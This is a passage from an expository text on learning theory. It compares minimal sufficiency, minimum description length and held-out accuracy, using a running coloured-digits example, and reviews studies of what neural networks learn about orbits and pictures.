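The sender must also say which abstraction is in use. A code that treats the four candidates equally uses 2 bits to identify each one, so these bits do not affect the ranking.

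| Abstraction | Parameters | Bits per label | Total, 30 items | Total, 60 items | Total, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 2 | 0.610 | 23.2 | 42.5 | 620 |
| Shape and colour | 4 | 0.511 | 25.2 | 42.5 | 531 |
| Shape alone | 2 | 0.811 | 29.2 | 54.6 | 821 |
| Constant | 1 | 1.000 | 32.5 | 63.0 | 1,005 |

Colour alone gives the shortest description of a small sample. Adding shape saves 0.098 bits per item but requires two more parameters, which together take log₂ n bits to describe. Using both therefore gives a shorter description than colour alone once 0.098n exceeds log₂ n, at about 60 items. If we allow all fifteen ways of sorting the inputs, the three-cell abstraction that merges red low with green high gives the shortest description between about 34 and 163 items. These totals are averages over possible samples, and the number of bits assigned to the parameters is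 only a rough approximation when n is small.

Shape alone never gives the shortest description. It has as many parameters as colour but needs 0.20 more bits per item, so the difference in total length grows with the number of items. At 1,000 items the difference is about 201 bits, and shape would give the shorter description only if the description language needed over 201 more bits to state colour than to state shape.

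### The Occam bound

If examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, a short rule that fits many of them is unlikely to be badly wrong. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) presents a proof of this.

Consider a rule whose true error rate is more than ε. It gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all n examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most 2^L rules with descriptions of L bits. The probability that any bad rule among them fits all the examples is therefore at most 2^L · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit rule that fits all n examples satisfies

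error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0) / 10,000, or about 0.7%. The argument works because there are few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit by accident. It does not require the world to be simple. A long rule may be just as accurate, but the bound on its error is weaker.

The counting argument also applies to a rule that a learner can reconstruct from a few of its training examples. Goldberg and colleagues discuss an unknown rectangle in the plane, with sides parallel to the axes, where points inside are positive and points outside are negative. The learner keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points and draws the smallest rectangle around them. Stating the corners exactly could take infinitely many bits, but there are fewer than n⁴ ways to choose up to four examples from n. With 10,000 examples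 and δ = 0.05, counting these choices in place of the 2^L rules gives an error of at most 0.4%.

Most useful rules make some mistakes on the training data. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give a version for these rules, in which the true error exceeds the training error by at most

√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For the same 100-bit rule, this margin is 6.0 percentage points. It also shrinks more slowly, because halving it takes four times as many examples.

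Both versions apply only to new cases from the distribution that produced the training data. A code could name the rule "guess 1 for red" in 2 bits, because only four rules guess a digit's label from its colour. If this rule is right for 85% of 10,000 pooled training digits, the second bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, at least 83.5% accuracy on new digits from the same pool. The bound does not cover the test environment, where the rule is right 10% of the time.

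### Predictions that merge with the truth

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proved that MDL forecasts converge to those of the true distribution, even if the observations are not independent and their statistics change over time. The proof assumes that the learner has a countable list of candidate distributions over infinite sequences, each with a description length, and that the true distribution is on the list. After each observation, the learner selects the candidate that gives the shortest two-part description of the data so far and uses it to forecast the rest. With probability 1, the largest gap between the forecast and true probabilities of any event shrinks to zero, even when events that depend on the whole infinite future are included.

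The reason is easiest to see when every candidate predicts a single sequence with certainty. The learner uses the simplest candidate that has not yet failed. Each wrong prediction permanently eliminates a candidate, so if the true candidate is the mth simplest, the learner makes at most m − 1 mistakes. When the candidates are probabilistic, the learner may alternate between two of them forever, but their forecasts become indistinguishable.

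The convergence can be slow. If the truth is 1,000th on the list, the learner may make up to 999 mistakes, whereas a Bayesian who takes a weighted vote among the surviving candidates makes at most about 20. In the probabilistic case, Hutter's bound on the total error of the next-step forecasts grows exponentially with the description length of the truth, while the Bayesian bound grows only in proportion to it. For forecasts of the whole future, the delay cannot be bounded. If the truth is "1 for the first n steps, then 0" and "always 1" is simpler, the learner will believe "always 1" until the sequence changes, however large n is.

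The list could also include a process in which red indicates label 1 for the first 10,000 digits and label 0 afterwards. Hutter's theorem covers this process, but the learner might discover the change only by making mistakes and then seeing the correct labels. A learner that stops receiving labels after training can't correct itself this way. Like the Occam bound, the theorem is a guarantee about the process that produces the learner's data.

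The theorem also requires one of the candidates to be true. Hutter considers it an exaggeration to say that MDL can do without this assumption. A learner can run the method when every candidate is false, but he thinks it will work well only if one of them is at least close to the truth.

### Describing an abstraction map

In the digit example, every abstraction had a description of the same length. An agent that must abstract from its whole history of observations, actions and rewards can choose from far more maps from histories to states, and some are much more complicated than others. One map gives each history its own state. It loses no information, but the agent never visits the same state twice, so it cannot learn the value of its actions. Another map puts every history in a single state, which makes learning easy but averages over situations that call for different actions.

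Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, proposes an algorithm that uses MDL to choose between such maps. The agent runs Q-learning on the states of each candidate map ψ, and then selects the map that minimises

MSE(ψ) + α K(ψ).

MSE is the mean squared difference between the long-run rewards the agent predicted and those it observed. K is the length of the shortest program that computes the map, and α sets the relative weight of MSE and K.

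Majeed offers this as a pseudo-algorithm, with no proof that it finds a good abstraction. With a fixed α, the penalty for complexity never fades, so the agent could keep a map that is too coarse however much data it collects. If the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², describing n of them takes n · MSE / (2σ² ln 2) bits plus a constant, so the score matches a description length only when α = 2σ² ln 2 / n, which shrinks as n grows. No program can compute K for every map, so a practical version would also need a more limited description language.

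Majeed contrasts his method with an earlier one by Hutter, which counts the bits needed to encode the agent's sequence of states and then the rewards, given those states. With a coarse map, the states take fewer bits to encode but the rewards take more. Majeed's method instead measures the length of the program that computes the map.

### Neural networks

A plain two-part code works badly for neural networks because their weights need so many bits to describe. One million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. The 60,000 training labels of MNIST take only about 199,000 bits without a model, so under this code such a network could never give the shortest description. The Occam bound is also useless here, because it limits the error rate only to at most 370, and no error rate can exceed 1. For the bound to fall to 10%, a network that fits every label would need a description of about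 8,650 bits.

One response is to compress the network. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe a method that has produced non-vacuous bounds for deep learning, meaning bounds low enough to rule something out. The method restricts the weights to a set of allowed levels, encodes them with a variable-length code, and trains the weights and levels together to minimise a version of the bound. A network with very many weights can therefore have a short description if training finds weights that compress well. The guarantee applies to the compressed network, which may behave differently from one trained in the usual way.

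The prequential code transmits the labels without transmitting the network's weights. The sender trains a network on the first block of labels, uses it to encode the next block, retrains on all the labels so far, and continues until every block is encoded. A receiver with the same inputs, training program and random seed can reproduce each network from the labels decoded so far. The total code length is small if the network learns from few examples, however many weights it has.

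The prequential length scores the whole learning procedure, including the order of the data, and does not give a short description of the final network. Recovering the final weights by rerunning that procedure requires all the training labels as well as the program, so the prequential length cannot replace L in the Occam bound.

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Goldberg and colleagues note that the probabilities these models assign also determine code lengths. If training passes through a text only once, and the model predicts each token before learning from it, the sum of the training losses is the prequential code length of the text. A two-part code would also have to state the model's weights, which would take 16 billion bits for a billion weights at 16 bits each.

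Finding the shortest description can be very hard, whichever code a learner uses. The length of the shortest program that prints a given string is uncomputable in general. Limiting the program's running time makes the problem computable, but probably still intractable. Goldberg and colleagues explain that if secure one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes, no efficient algorithm can always tell whether a string has a short program that runs within a given time. The Occam bound holds for any rule that fits the examples and has a short enough description, so a learner does not need to find the shortest rule to use it.

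## How sufficiency and description length differ

Minimal sufficiency and minimum description length both favour compression. Minimal sufficiency measures it by I(X;T), the information that an abstraction T keeps about its input X, while minimum description length counts the bits needed to describe both the abstraction and the data.

### Two meanings of compression

Suppose the input is 20 fair coin flips, and the abstraction is a table that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The output keeps at most one bit of information about the input, but if the table was filled in at random, writing it down takes about a million bits. A clever code is very unlikely to shorten the description much, since any code chosen in advance saves more than 20 bits on fewer than one in a million of these tables.

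The identity map, which outputs its input unchanged, is the opposite case. On 1,000 random bits it keeps all 1,000, but its description is only a few words long. With 20 coin flips as the input, all four combinations are possible:

| Abstraction | Bits kept about the input | Bits needed to write it down |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the number of heads is odd | 1 | very few |
| Random truth table | about 1 | about 1 million |
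| Identity map | 20 | very few |
| Random one-to-one recoding | 20 | about 19.5 million |

I(X;T) and the description length of a map are independent because they depend on different things. I(X;T) depends on which inputs share a cell and how probable they are. Shuffling the names of the inputs would leave it unchanged, but would turn a simple rule such as "odd number of heads" into a random-looking table. The description length does not depend on how often each input occurs. The identity map has the same short description even if its input never varies, in which case it keeps no information.

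The information bottleneck penalises only I(X;T), so a simple rule scores no better than a random table that is equally informative about the target. In the running example, colour and shape each keep one bit. If the inputs were real images, a few lines of code could compare the amounts of red and green, but a program to tell high digits from low ones would be much longer.

### Compressing states and parameters

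"Compression" has further technical meanings in research on neural networks. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, distinguish two kinds. *State-space compression* occurs when a summary of a network's activity predicts its own future better than the individual units do. *Parameter-space compression* occurs when networks with different underlying settings arrive at the same representation. Neither kind refers to the length of an abstraction's description.

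Rajpal and Goodman studied a network of 500 units with fixed random connections, which fed into a small trained layer. The network had to predict the next point of a chaotic trajectory. They measured state-space compression by

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_i I(X_t^i; V_{t+1}),

where V_t is the summary at time t and X_t^i is the activity of unit i. They also added a correction for information that pairs of units share. For parameter-space compression, they trained 100 versions of the network with different settings, such as the strength of the input. Their measure Λ is 1 if the quality of the representation reveals nothing about the settings, and 0 if it reveals as much as the raw activity does.

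Parameter-space compression came first. Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, reaching half of that increase by about epoch 8 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Ψ fell for about ten epochs before rising, and reached half of its increase only by about epoch 40. When Rajpal and Goodman trained the networks on scrambled or unrelated targets, Λ still rose to about 0.85, but Ψ did not recover. Some of the early independence from the settings therefore did not come from learning the task.

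The experiment used only one architecture, and Ψ was negative throughout, so only its changes are informative. The trained layer had 5,010 parameters at every epoch, so a code listing them all at a fixed precision would have had the same length throughout training, while both measures changed. The invariance also differs from the kind that the coloured digits require, because it concerns changes to the network's settings, not to the environment.

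### A coin record in two parts

Sufficiency and description length are still closely connected. Suppose a sender transmits 100 tosses, 70 of them heads, by first stating the number of heads and then stating which sequence with that many heads occurred. The number takes 6.7 bits, as in the earlier two-part code. There are about 2.9 × 10²⁵ sequences with 70 heads, so identifying one takes 84.6 bits, for a total of 91.3 bits.

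If both people knew the coin's bias θ, they could choose a better code for the number of heads. Stating that there were 70 would take 3.5 bits if θ were 0.7 and 15.4 bits if the coin were fair. But the second part would take 84.6 bits in either case, because the number of heads is sufficient for θ. If the sender instead began with the number of heads in the first 50 tosses, the best code for the rest of the message would depend on θ.

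However, the total length does not single out the number of heads. Suppose each half of the record has 35 heads. Once we have stated that there are 70 heads overall, stating this split takes another 2.5 bits, but specifying the exact sequence then takes 2.5 fewer bits, so the total length is unchanged.

| What the sender states first | Bits for this part | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
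| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Number of heads | 6.7 | 84.6 | 91.3 |
| Number of heads in each half | 9.2 | 82.1 | 91.3 |
| Full record | 91.3 | 0 | 91.3 |

The last three summaries are all sufficient and give the same total. To find the minimal one, the sender needs an extra rule that breaks ties in favour of the shortest first part.

### The algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic

In 1974, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed extending this idea to any string of data, without assuming any probabilities. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A model of x is a finite set S that contains it, such as the set of all 100-toss records with 70 heads. Describing x by stating S and then the position of x within S takes

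K(S) + log₂|S| bits,

where |S| is the number of strings in the set. Up to a constant, this can never be less than K(x). If it equals K(x) up to a constant, the set is *optimal*, and its shortest program is an *algorithmic sufficient statistic*. The shortest such program, over all optimal sets, is the *algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic*. It represents the structure in x, and the position of x within the set represents the noise.

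*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string x that has 0 in every odd position and random bits in the even positions. The set of all such strings is optimal. The set that contains only x is also optimal, but its program must list the random bits, so it includes noise as structure. The set of all strings of the same length is not optimal because it doesn't capture the pattern of zeros.

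Gács, Tromp and Vitányi show in *Algorithmic Statistics* that a function is a sufficient statistic in the probabilistic sense if and only if it is, with high probability, sufficient in the algorithmic sense.

The two notions can differ for individual records. The number of heads is always minimal sufficient for a coin's unknown bias. If 100 tosses give 50 heads, stating that number takes 6.7 bits but shortens the rest of the description by only 3.7. Even with a code designed for fair coins, stating the number would take as many bits as it saves, so the simplest optimal set is typically the set of all 100-toss records. If the record is 70 heads followed by 30 tails, a short program can print it, so the set of all records with 70 heads is far from optimal.

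The algorithmic version also has no separate target. Every regularity in x counts as structure, so the structure of a handwritten digit's image would include any pattern in the paper it was written on. An abstraction that is minimal sufficient for the label would discard this pattern if it were unrelated to the label.

### The structure function

Kolmogorov's *structure function* shows how much noise remains as the limit on the model's complexity increases:

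h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }.

Suppose x is a record of a million tosses with about 700,000 heads and no other regularity. If the model contains only the length of the record, the remainder takes a million bits. Adding the number of heads to the model takes at most about 20 more bits and reduces the remainder to about 881,000 bits. After that, each extra bit in the model removes only one bit from the remainder, as in the coin table. The minimal sufficient statistic is at the point where α + h_x(α) first reaches K(x). Simpler models leave out some of the structure, and more complex ones start to include noise.

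We can also judge a model by whether x is typical of it. The *randomness deficiency*, log₂|S| − K(x | S), is the number of bits one could save by exploiting special features of x within S. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that for every limit α, a set that gives the shortest two-part description also has the smallest randomness deficiency, up to terms logarithmic in the string's length. This holds for every individual string, even if the true source is not among the models.

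The theorem strongly supports minimising description length when the goal is to explain the data already collected. But *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (Nannen, 2010) distinguishes this goal from predicting future data with low error. A set can capture all the structure in one record without showing how the next record will differ.

A string may also have no simple sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the structure function can have almost any non-increasing shape. For some strings, the simplest optimal set is essentially the set containing only the string, so no simple model separates its structure from its noise. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) surveys attempts to bring the theory closer to practice by restricting which sets count as models.

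The structure function is also hard to compute. A program can approach the best model by finding shorter and shorter two-part descriptions, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached that model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the smallest randomness deficiency is even harder to compute, because no program can approach it steadily from above or from below.

### When the shortest description finds the structure

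Minimising K(S) + log₂|S| and breaking ties in favour of the simplest set gives the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, study a more general criterion called *ideal MDL*. It selects the hypothesis H that minimises

K(H) + K(D | H),

where K(D | H) is the length of the shortest program that produces the data D when given H. Ties again go to the simplest hypothesis. Vitányi and Li state that for finite sets, this criterion also selects the minimal sufficient statistic.

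This agreement depends on charging the full log₂|S| bits for the second part. The shortest program for D can use any regularity in the data, including one that H does not mention. A trivial hypothesis such as "any string of this length" can then tie with the best one, because the program for D captures all the structure. The tie-break would select the trivial hypothesis even for highly structured data. Vitányi and Li recognise this problem later in the paper and give two conditions that rule it out:

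- the data must be typical of the hypothesis, so that −log₂ Pr(D | H) is no larger than K(D | H);
- the hypothesis must be typical of the prior P, in the same sense.

If both conditions hold, then

K(D | H) + K(H) − c ≤ −log₂ Pr(D | H) − log₂ P(H) ≤ K(D | H) + K(H),

where c is the number of bits needed to describe the two probability distributions. The middle expression is what a Bayesian minimises when choosing the most probable hypothesis. The two methods therefore choose nearly equally good hypotheses if c is small. The condition on the prior always holds for the *universal prior*, which gives H a probability of about 2^(−K(H)).

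The condition on the data can fail. Suppose that 1,000 tosses all land heads, and H is "the coin is fair". Then −log₂ Pr(D | H) is 1,000 bits, but a program that prints 1,000 heads needs only about 17 bits plus a constant. Without the condition, this record would hardly count against the fair coin in ideal MDL. The condition makes the fair coin inadmissible, so the method selects the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, which is wrong if the coin was fair. Vitányi and Li accept that the method can select a false simple hypothesis when the data are untypical of the true one. That seems reasonable, since no method could reliably identify the source of such a record.

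### Observers with limited computing power

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this makes it a poor measure of what a real learner can find in data. They consider only programs that can calculate probabilities and generate samples within a time limit T. Let P\* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

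where |P| is the program's length and X is a random data set. The length of P\* is the *epiplexity* of X, which measures the structure visible to the observer. The expected log loss of P\* is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what looks like noise.

A pseudorandom generator shows how much the time limit matters. It turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. An observer with unlimited time could describe a million-bit output by giving the generator and a seed of, for instance, 256 bits. Assuming such generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the output has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

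Finzi and colleagues also tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update according to a fixed rule. There are 256 rules of the kind they used, so naming one takes 8 bits. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its starting state. With unlimited computation, any of these rules would have a short description and leave no noise. The trained models gave different results for each rule:

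| Rule | Progress in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Learned quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Low | High |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | High | Medium |

These results depend on what neural networks can learn as well as on a time limit. Simulating rule 30 directly takes only 3,072 cell updates (64 × 48), so a short, fast program could predict it perfectly. Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks because searching all programs is intractable, and they present their measurements as upper bounds and proxies.

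Finzi and colleagues' simpler method for estimating epiplexity takes the total length of the prequential code, which covers both the data and the final model, and subtracts the final model's log loss on the same data. The remainder is an estimate for the model alone. For the 100 coin tosses, it is 91.8 − 88.1 ≈ 3.7 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also estimates the description length of a trained predictor from its prequential code. The subtraction isn't rigorous, because both totals may be longer than the shortest possible descriptions. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a stricter method, which encodes the training of one network on data generated by another. It is typically 2 to 10 times slower and gives smaller estimates, but the two methods often rank data sets similarly. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method naturally provides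 a signal that takes little enough compute to be used for training a network directly.

The theory does not yet explain how real data could have large amounts of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but they acknowledge that this is very modest compared with their estimates for some natural data. What counts as structure also depends on what information the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives an example in which a risk model can learn a great deal from simulated market crises unless the model already has the simulator's code. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" both for a description length and for the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment.

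Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee generalisation to any particular new task. The structure that a limited observer finds may also be a shortcut. Suppose an observer of real digit images has time to read the colour but not the shape. In 1,000 pooled training labels, this observer would find about 610 bits of noise, compared with 511 for an observer who could use both. Even without the time limit, the shortest description might still use only colour. If a program for recognising shape took 10,000 bits to describe, adding it would shorten the total description only after about 100,000 digits.

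## Predictive accuracy and what it cannot distinguish

Testing for sufficiency requires the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and computing description length requires a code for hypotheses. A learner with neither can still fit a predictor on some of its data and score it on the rest.

### Held-out testing and cross-validation

In *held-out testing*, the learner sets aside m cases at random, fits a predictor on the others, and averages its loss over the m cases. This average is an unbiased estimate of the predictor's expected loss on future cases if the held-out cases are independent draws from the distribution in which the predictor will operate and played no part in fitting or choosing it. For a predictor that is right 85% of the time, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is √(0.85 × 0.15 / m), or 1.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases.

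Holding out cases leaves fewer for fitting. *Cross-validation* divides the sample into equal parts, called folds, and holds out each one in turn. With 60 digits and five folds, the learner fits five predictors on 48 digits each, scores each on the remaining 12, and averages the results. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, this average estimates the learning procedure's expected loss over training sets of 48 digits, not the loss of any single predictor. The learner then usually refits on all 60 digits, so the estimate tends to be slightly too high for the final predictor.

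Cross-validation can mislead on a particular sample because the training sets overlap. Suppose a sample has 50 zeros and 50 ones, and a rule always guesses the more common label in its training set. If one case is held out at a time, removing a 1 leaves 50 zeros and 49 ones, so the rule guesses 0. Removing a 0 makes it guess 1. The estimated accuracy is therefore 0%, although the rule will be right half the time on new cases. Confidence intervals around the estimate can also be unreliable. *Cross-validation* (2021) credits the statistician Frank Harrell with pointing this out for logistic regression with very many variables. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates held-out log loss without holding out any data, by adding a penalty for each parameter to the training loss.

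### Log loss can detect lost information

The lowest average log loss from an abstraction T is H(Y | T), and the lowest from the whole input is H(Y | X). Because T is a function of X, learning T adds nothing for someone who already has X, so H(Y | X) = H(Y | X, T). The best loss from T exceeds the best loss from X by

H(Y | T) − H(Y | X, T) = I(X;Y | T),

which is the information about the label that T leaves behind in the input. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) identifies this difference with an average divergence, in this case that of p(y | x) from p(y | t). It is zero only if T is sufficient.

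For the pooled digits, a forecast based on colour alone gives every red digit a probability of 0.85 of having label 1. The correct probability is 0.944 for red high digits, which make up 67.5% of the red ones, and 0.654 for red low digits. Using 0.85 instead raises the expected log loss by 0.064 bits for red high digits and 0.170 bits for red low digits, or 0.098 bits on average. By symmetry, the average increase is the same for green digits. About 115 held-out digits are enough to make this gap twice its standard error.

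The identity compares the best possible predictors, which a learner rarely has. Finding a predictor that does better with the whole input is good evidence that T is not sufficient, but a failed search does not show that T is sufficient, because it may have missed such a predictor.

### Zero-one accuracy can miss it

Zero-one accuracy has no such property. A red low digit has label 1 with probability 0.654, so the best guess from shape and colour together still follows the colour. The best guess from colour alone is therefore the same on every digit, and both are right 85% of the time, although colour alone loses 0.098 bits. Equal accuracy thus does not imply that an abstraction is sufficient. A sufficient abstraction does preserve the best accuracy, and one that loses I bits lowers it by at most √(I ln 2 / 2).

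The information an abstraction must keep depends on the loss, as in Nikolaou's number task. According to *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026), squared loss may require only the conditional mean. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* proves that an abstraction that is minimal for one loss is insufficient for any strictly more demanding one. For example, suppose a bet on label 1 wins £1 if the label is 1 and loses £9 otherwise, so it is worth making only when the probability of label 1 is above 0.9. Someone who sees both hints can bet on the red high digits and gain 44p per bet on average, but someone who sees only colour should never bet, because the probability given colour alone is never above 0.85.

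### The digits on held-out data

The table gives the expected scores of each abstraction when the learner fits its forecasts on the pooled training distribution.

| Abstraction | Accuracy, held-out training data | Accuracy, test environment | Log loss, held-out training data | Log loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 85% | 10% | 0.51 | 1.99 |
| Colour alone | 85% | 10% | 0.61 | 2.49 |
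| Shape alone | 75% | 75% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shape is the invariant worth having, but it ranks below both abstractions that use colour on a validation set from the training distribution. Log loss separates the pair of colour and shape from colour alone, but still ranks shape below both. More validation data only makes the learner more confident in this ranking. With 1,000 held-out digits, the 10-point difference between colour and shape is already more than five standard errors. In the test environment, the two abstractions that use colour do worse than the constant on both accuracy and log loss.

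### Underspecification

In other cases, held-out accuracy cannot rank the candidates. Suppose the training pool contained only digits whose shape and colour agreed, so that every high digit was red and every low digit green. Guessing by shape and guessing by colour would then give the same answers, which would be right 94.4% of the time. No validation set from this pool, however large, could separate the two rules, but in the test environment the shape rule would be right 75% of the time and the colour rule 10%.

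A learning problem is *underspecified* when predictors with equal held-out scores behave differently on other data. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called a similar situation the Rashomon effect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) presented underspecification as a threat to the credibility of the whole field.

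Lehman and Stanley (2026) give a simple example in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Between −1 and 1, |x| is identical to a repeating triangle wave, so more data from that interval cannot distinguish them. At x = 1.5, however, |x| gives 1.5 and the triangle wave gives 0.5.

### Predicting orbits without the force law

Two models can also predict equally well on one task but differ in how useful they are for the next. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, and Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained only to predict orbits tends towards Newton's law when it learns new tasks.

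They simulated solar systems with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million sequences. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

Vafa and colleagues next trained the network further to output the force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple baseline, given the true masses, positions and velocities, predicted the forces well from the two most similar training cases.

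In a larger test, they trained the network on force magnitudes from simulated systems and used *symbolic regression* to search for a formula that fits its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When applied to the comparison method's predictions, the search found Newton's law every time.

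A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so one could object that the positions do not contain enough information to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues largely met this objection by giving the network two force values from each system in the larger test. The masses are constant within a system, so only the distance varied. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search still failed to find Newton's law.

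The strange formulas are weak evidence by themselves, because symbolic regression returns a formula no matter how poor the predictions are. Vafa and colleagues got stronger evidence from a more general test. They made 100 small data sets in which the output was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies' outputs were often similar for very different physical states and different for similar states.

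Another of their experiments suggests a reason. An agent on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays, choosing at random among the moves that are legal at its position. Networks trained to predict the next move always gave a legal move as their top prediction. But the minimal sufficient abstraction for the next move has only three cells: the left end, the right end, and the three middle positions, which all allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on new tasks that depended on the exact position, the networks tended to confuse positions with the same legal moves. The same happened with board positions in Othello. As with contrastive learning, a network trained for one target may lack distinctions that a later target requires.

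### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how positions were encoded by Vafa and colleagues, who divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear readout recovered the coordinates from the network's codes for the bins with an R² of only about 0.86, which Liu and colleagues consider too imprecise to calculate distances reliably.

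They trained new networks on a simpler task, with one planet, continuous coordinates and some noise added to the past positions. They also varied how many past positions the network received. For a short time step Δ, Newton's law determines the next position from the last two:

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ² a(t),

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only two positions has to calculate this acceleration, or something equivalent, to predict well. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

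| Past positions available | R² for reading out the force | R² for reading out the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions also predicted more accurately. A learner who chose between them by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the one from which the force is harder to recover.

Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can represent the force, but in an easier setting than the original study's. Every star had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Their linear readout also shows only that the network contains information about the force. They did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether a network would use that information on a new task. They suggest that force-based models generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

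### The same picture from different networks

If two predictors agree on every input, no test of their outputs can tell them apart. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that come very close to such agreement. Each network draws a single picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

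The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the software produced variations on them. One of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it in a standard layered form without changing the computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. After 100,000 steps, it drew an effectively identical skull.

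The two networks had very different internal structures. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight of the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing a weight of the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of structure a *unified factored representation* and the second a *fractured entangled representation*. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, and the disorder remained when they used more conventional neurons or looked for order along other directions in the network's activity.

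The differences in structure can affect what the network learns next, even though they cannot affect the current picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the two representations as equivalent on observed data but says they differ under intervention. Kumar and colleagues add that compression alone may not produce the better structure, because the shortest network for drawing a skull might have no separate control for the mouth.

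Three pictures are a narrow basis for conclusions about large models. For language models, Kumar and colleagues mostly offer isolated failures as evidence. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. Kumar and colleagues accept that its internal structure may have improved, but they argue that having had more examples could also explain its success.

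Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks in some circumstances. They repeatedly removed neurons that closely duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, reducing one network from 5,477 weights to 343. To measure order, they changed each weight slightly and counted how often an image-recognition model still recognised the object in the network's picture. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero on all three pictures, while theirs scored above zero. The score peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture. It is an imperfect measure of order because weights that hardly affect the picture also raise it.

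Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the original study, tested whether internal structure affects later learning. They repeatedly trained networks towards a variation of the original pattern and back again, using only part of the input range, and then measured how much the output had deteriorated on the rest. For the function |x|, a hand-built network can control the slope on both sides with a single weight, so training on the right side also adjusts the left side correctly. Networks with this kind of structure forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones, both for |x| and for the Picbreeder images.

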